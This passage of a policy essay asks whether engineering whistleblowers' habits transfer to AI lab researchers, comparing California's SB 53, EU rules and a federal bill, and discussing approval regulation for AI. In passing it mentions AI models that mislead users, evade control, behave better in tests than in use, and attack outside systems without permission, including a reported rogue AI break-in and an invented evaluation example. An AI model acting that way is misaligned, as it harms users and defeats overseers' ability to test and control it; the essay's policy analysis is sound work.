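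Some people who leave still contribute to safety work, though. Two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, where Ziegler's job is to test the company's alignment work for weaknesses. Former employees can also help those who stay, as Barbara Moulton did when she advised Kelsey after leaving the FDA. Coxon's resignation similarly gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to speak.

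Whether to stay or resign depends largely on what a person could still achieve inside. A researcher whose objections can stop a release probably does more good by staying. The public loses much less when someone leaves after managers have stopped listening to them, as Thiokol's managers stopped listening to Boisjoly. The terms of departure matter too. If Kokotajlo had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, the company would have lost a careful employee and the public would have gained nothing.

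### Are the warnings a kind of advertising?

Some people suspect that warnings about AI help to sell it. Calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power, and withholding a model makes a company look responsible. Jackson expected critics to accuse OpenAI of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra to excite investors, and agrees that dramatic claims by AI executives have made the technology seem more impressive.

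Jackson replies that many people in the field sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors had recently reacted badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI also gave up a launch on the eve of its conference. These are good reasons to doubt that the cancellation was merely a stunt, but a company can have mixed motives, and it might reasonably accept a delay of a few weeks to gain a reputation for caution.

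The suspicion that these statements are publicity is more plausible for broad statements than for specific ones. Any lab can say that AI might be dangerous without giving anything up. A lab looks worse when it admits that a particular model misled its users, or that it has no plan for a problem it expects to face. Kokotajlo's refusal is the hardest to explain as publicity for his employer, because he was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise it.

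## Do the engineering exemplars transfer to AI labs?

A researcher at an AI lab can recheck a result, admit a mistake or put an objection in writing, just as LeMessurier, Kelsey and Boisjoly did. Whether doing so changes anything depends largely on circumstances, and most of those that helped LeMessurier and Kelsey succeed are weaker in a lab.

Lab researchers also have no licence to lose and no binding code. Computing societies publish codes of ethics, but no state board can bar someone who breaks one from training or testing models. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, observe that AI is only beginning to develop professional structures like those that help regulate medicine. The lack of a binding code may not matter much for guidance, since the computing exemplars Huff interviewed never mentioned a code, but it matters more for protection. A licensed engineer can tell a manager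 that signing would put their licence at risk. A lab researcher can't, though neither can the many engineers in industry who are exempt from licensing.

### The seven conditions in a lab

AI labs understand the danger of some faults well and of others poorly. A lab can be about as sure that a filter was off as an engineer can be that a joint has too few bolts, but it is much harder to know what harm could follow. LeMessurier's figures also turned out to be disputable, though he and Davenport at least agreed on how to check them.

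AI labs often have no agreed method for measuring whether a model is dangerous. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the company had promised. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model had not shown "long-range autonomy" in proxy tests (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI had also said that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so neither the company nor a researcher who thought the model was dangerous could have proved their case.

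Few researchers have the authority to stop a release. The main American law on the subject, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first of its kind in the country. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they review risk assessments before deploying a model, but it gives no employee a veto. Most researchers can therefore only advise, like Boisjoly, although researchers' concerns did lead OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

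The main difference from the FDA case is that an AI lab in the United States usually needs no outside approval to release a model. Kelsey could delay a drug's approval by calling its application incomplete. Under California's SB 53, a large lab must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the day it deploys a new model, but no one has to approve the summary. The state's attorney general can sue over an inadequate report, but the Act provides only for a fine, so the model can stay on sale during the suit.

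The letter that more than 1,300 lab employees signed in July 2026 suggests that a worried researcher will find plenty of sympathetic colleagues. Boisjoly had sympathetic colleagues too, but he lacked a manager like Smith. Outsiders can't easily judge how many such managers the labs have.

Staff can remedy many specific faults by rerunning a test, correcting a setting or holding a model back for a few weeks. But nobody has a repair comparable to LeMessurier's steel plates for a model whose aims may differ from what its developers intended, because researchers cannot yet reliably correct those aims or check that a correction worked.

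Another difference is that when one AI lab holds back a model, its rivals may release theirs anyway. Once welders had strengthened the Citicorp tower, no competing bank could bring the danger back, and any other company that wanted to sell thalidomide would also have needed FDA approval. Competition is a serious problem if the danger comes from the technology as a whole, but it is a poor excuse for releasing a defective product. If a model gives its users false reports, delaying it protects those users whatever competitors do.

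The personal consequences are unpredictable. In September 2026 OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an independent evaluator or auditor. Two days later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch and two co-authors (2026), reports that one of the three had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and the researchers deny going beyond their jobs. Koch supports AI whistleblowers and is not neutral. Whoever is right, other employees may now be warier of talking to evaluators.

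Much also depends on the employer. AIWI cites an index that scored companies on whether they state clearly that confidentiality agreements cannot block safety reports. As of January 2026, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero.

Lab researchers have more outside bodies to turn to than Thiokol's engineers had on the night before the launch, but the law protects only some of the people who might contact those bodies, and only for some kinds of report.

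### Whom the law protects

The table compares the main protections in California and the European Union with those in a US federal bill.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection applies from August 2026 | Not passed by late August 2026 |
| People protected | Employees, with wider protection for those who handle serious risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | AI employees; a later version adds contractors |
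| What they can report | Breaches of the law; staff who handle serious risks can also report catastrophic dangers | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Breaches of the law and "substantial and specific" dangers |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the lab with power to act | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |
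| Main gaps | Contractors, outside evaluators, smaller dangers and statements to the press | Dangers that break no EU rule, and perhaps staff outside Europe | Statements to the press, and everything until it becomes law |

Under SB 53, a danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. Researchers therefore have to estimate the size of a disaster before they know whether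 the law protects them, which may well deter them from reporting.

Employees are in a stronger legal position when they report that their company has broken SB 53 itself. A large lab breaks it by ignoring its own safety framework or by making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish. An OpenAI employee could report this to the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe it.

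The Act also makes it easier for employees who handle serious risks to challenge a dismissal. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. LawAI is less impressed by the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, but the employee can also sue for damages.

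These provisions do not cover contractors or outside evaluators, who do much of the labs' safety testing. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. SB 53 also does not protect people who criticise a lab in public, which Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do.

The Act's separate rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. California said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold at which a company must report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

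The European Union protects more people than SB 53 does. Its AI Act extends a 2019 directive on whistleblowers to anyone who learns of a breach of the Act through their work and reports it. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which LawAI thinks would be valuable around San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. It protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

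European law protects people who report breaches, but this doesn't extend to dangers that involve no breach. The AI Act narrows the gap by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious risk may itself be a breach. It is less certain whether the protection reaches researchers outside Europe. The directive works through the national laws of member states, so a researcher in San Francisco could probably send the AI Office a report but might have no European court to turn to after being dismissed.

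In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, shows no progress since the day he introduced the bill, when the Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The amendment was still pending in late August, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called it the proposal's best chance. Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027.

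The federal text would fill an important gap because it covers "substantial and specific" dangers even when they are not catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government, and find it unclear whether current law would protect that person. Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. But federal action could weaken state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a separate House draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

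### A faulty test, a week before launch

An example shows how these conditions work together. Suppose an evaluator has tested whether a new model will attack outside computer systems without permission. The model attacked in 2 of 1,000 runs, or 0.2%, which is below the lab's limit of 1%. A week before launch, the evaluator discovers that a broken connection made attacks impossible in 800 of the runs. That leaves 2 attacks in 200 valid runs, or 1%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Repeating the 800 runs would take two weeks. The evaluator made the mistake, and nobody else has noticed it.

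With LeMessurier's advantages, the evaluator would head the firm that ran the test and could take the error and a two-week remedy directly to the lab's chief executive. An outside expert like Robertson would check the figures, and a public official with power over the product would hear about the problem. A lab that expected to pay for any harm would probably agree to wait. But the launch would still go ahead unless the evaluator persuaded somebody to delay it, and a range from 0.1% to 3.6% is much easier to dismiss than LeMessurier's one chance in sixteen.

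In Kelsey's position, the evaluator would work for a public agency whose approval the lab needed. The evaluator could hold up approval by sending a letter before the deadline saying that the application was incomplete because 800 valid results were missing, and would not have to show that the model was dangerous. The lab would complain, with some justification if the agency had made the mistake, so a supervisor like Smith would still matter.

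At a real lab, the evaluator would tell a manager, and senior staff would decide what to do without needing agreement from anyone outside the company. They might postpone the launch, or they might point out that 1% does not exceed the limit, that other tests went well and that a competitor is about to release a similar model.

SB 53 would give the evaluator some influence over what the lab publishes. Its ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A lab that published the 0.2% figure without knowing of the error could probably rely on this exception, but it could hardly do so after a written warning. The lab could still comply by publishing the corrected figure and launching on time, unless its own framework required it to wait. If it published the old figure anyway, the fine would be at most $1 million per violation. These fines apply only to companies with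 yearly revenue above $500 million, so each would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The evaluator should therefore write down which runs failed, the corrected result and how long a rerun would take, and send this to everyone who will decide on the release. A clear note makes it harder for managers to claim afterwards that they did not know, as two NASA managers did, although it does not stop a launch.

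### An FDA for AI

Governments could create Kelsey's position by law. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, studies what he calls approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before it takes a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. Companies test more carefully because they need approval, and the tests give the regulator evidence to support a refusal. A company that will need approval for its next product also has a reason to behave well with its current one.

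Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this system would suit the most advanced AI models yet. They compare AI with the conditions that make approval work for drugs:

- **A definable product.** A molecule stays the same after approval. Developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product that needs another review.
- **Known harms.** Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have statistics on how often it occurs. Nobody can list everything that an AI model might do wrong, let alone give each harm a probability. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.
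- **Visible development.** It is difficult to develop and sell a drug secretly, while a lab can train a model in private. Operators of data centres may notice the largest training runs, however, because these use so much computing power.
- **A small number of companies.** This holds fairly well while advanced models remain so expensive, but cheaper methods could let in many more developers, and some could move to countries with weaker rules.

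A review at release would also come too late to prevent break-ins during testing. Someone could steal an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug usually does no harm on the shelf. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of also requiring approval for large training runs. They note that drug regulation has trouble with enforcement too, citing a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

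The lack of known harms seems to me the most serious of these objections. Kelsey could say what evidence would satisfy her without knowing what was wrong with thalidomide. An AI regulator that could not specify such evidence would have to block everything or accept weak tests. But the objection is weaker against narrower demands. A regulator could already refuse a model because most of its test runs were invalid, as in the invented example, without predicting what the model might do.

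Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are permanent. The United States began regulating drugs in 1906 without a general power to veto them, and did not adopt the rules that followed thalidomide until 1962. Regulators could similarly start with lighter rules for AI and learn from them what to measure. In a preliminary essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so governments could try parts of an approval system without creating a whole agency. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach is risky because the worst harms may be hard to recover from if they come first.

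California is in effect trying it with SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The evidence will be useful only if someone checks it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

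Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill that includes a limited veto. According to a Politico report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in SB 53. Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The official in charge would have the power to block, which Boisjoly lacked, but would have to show that the harm was imminent, which Kelsey did not.

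### Habits without the institutions

The best argument for teaching lab researchers about these engineers is that researchers can check and document their work and admit their errors without a licence, veto power or a new law. Reading a sample of what a grader receives, as Redwood suggested after Anthropic's scoring error, does not take much courage. These habits are also more valuable when people disagree about how likely a danger is, because colleagues and regulators who cannot measure it depend heavily on an honest account of what the tests did and did not cover.

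The best argument against transfer is that Boisjoly had all these habits and still could not persuade Thiokol's managers. A lab could praise LeMessurier in its training courses and still leave every release decision to the people who profit from the release. The engineers' stories also offer little guidance to people such as Coxon, who object to the direction of a whole industry.
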